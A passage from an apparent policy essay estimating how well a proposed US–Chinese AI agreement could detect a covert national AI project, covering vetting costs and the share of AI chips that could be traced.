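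There seems to be no published estimate of how much vetting and compartmentalization would slow an AI project. The closest evidence is from Lin and colleagues, who found no significant loss of production efficiency at companies that moved accountants out of the United States. The comparison is limited because researchers on a covert AI project would be making the product, which accountants do not do.

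Estimates do exist for chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed US–Chinese deal whose designers, the AI Futures Project, think the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. If the total stock were two million H100s, the upper estimate of Nvidia's shipments in 2024, a state that obtained all the untraced chips would have 30,000. That is three times as many as in the 72-day training run described earlier, so the state could finish the same run in 24 days. Having only 30,000 chips would hardly prevent a violation of that size, but it would be a severe handicap in a race against a rival with millions. In *additional research for plan a*, the designers call their model of covert projects a best guess, and say that team members had different intuitions about it and that further work could improve it considerably.
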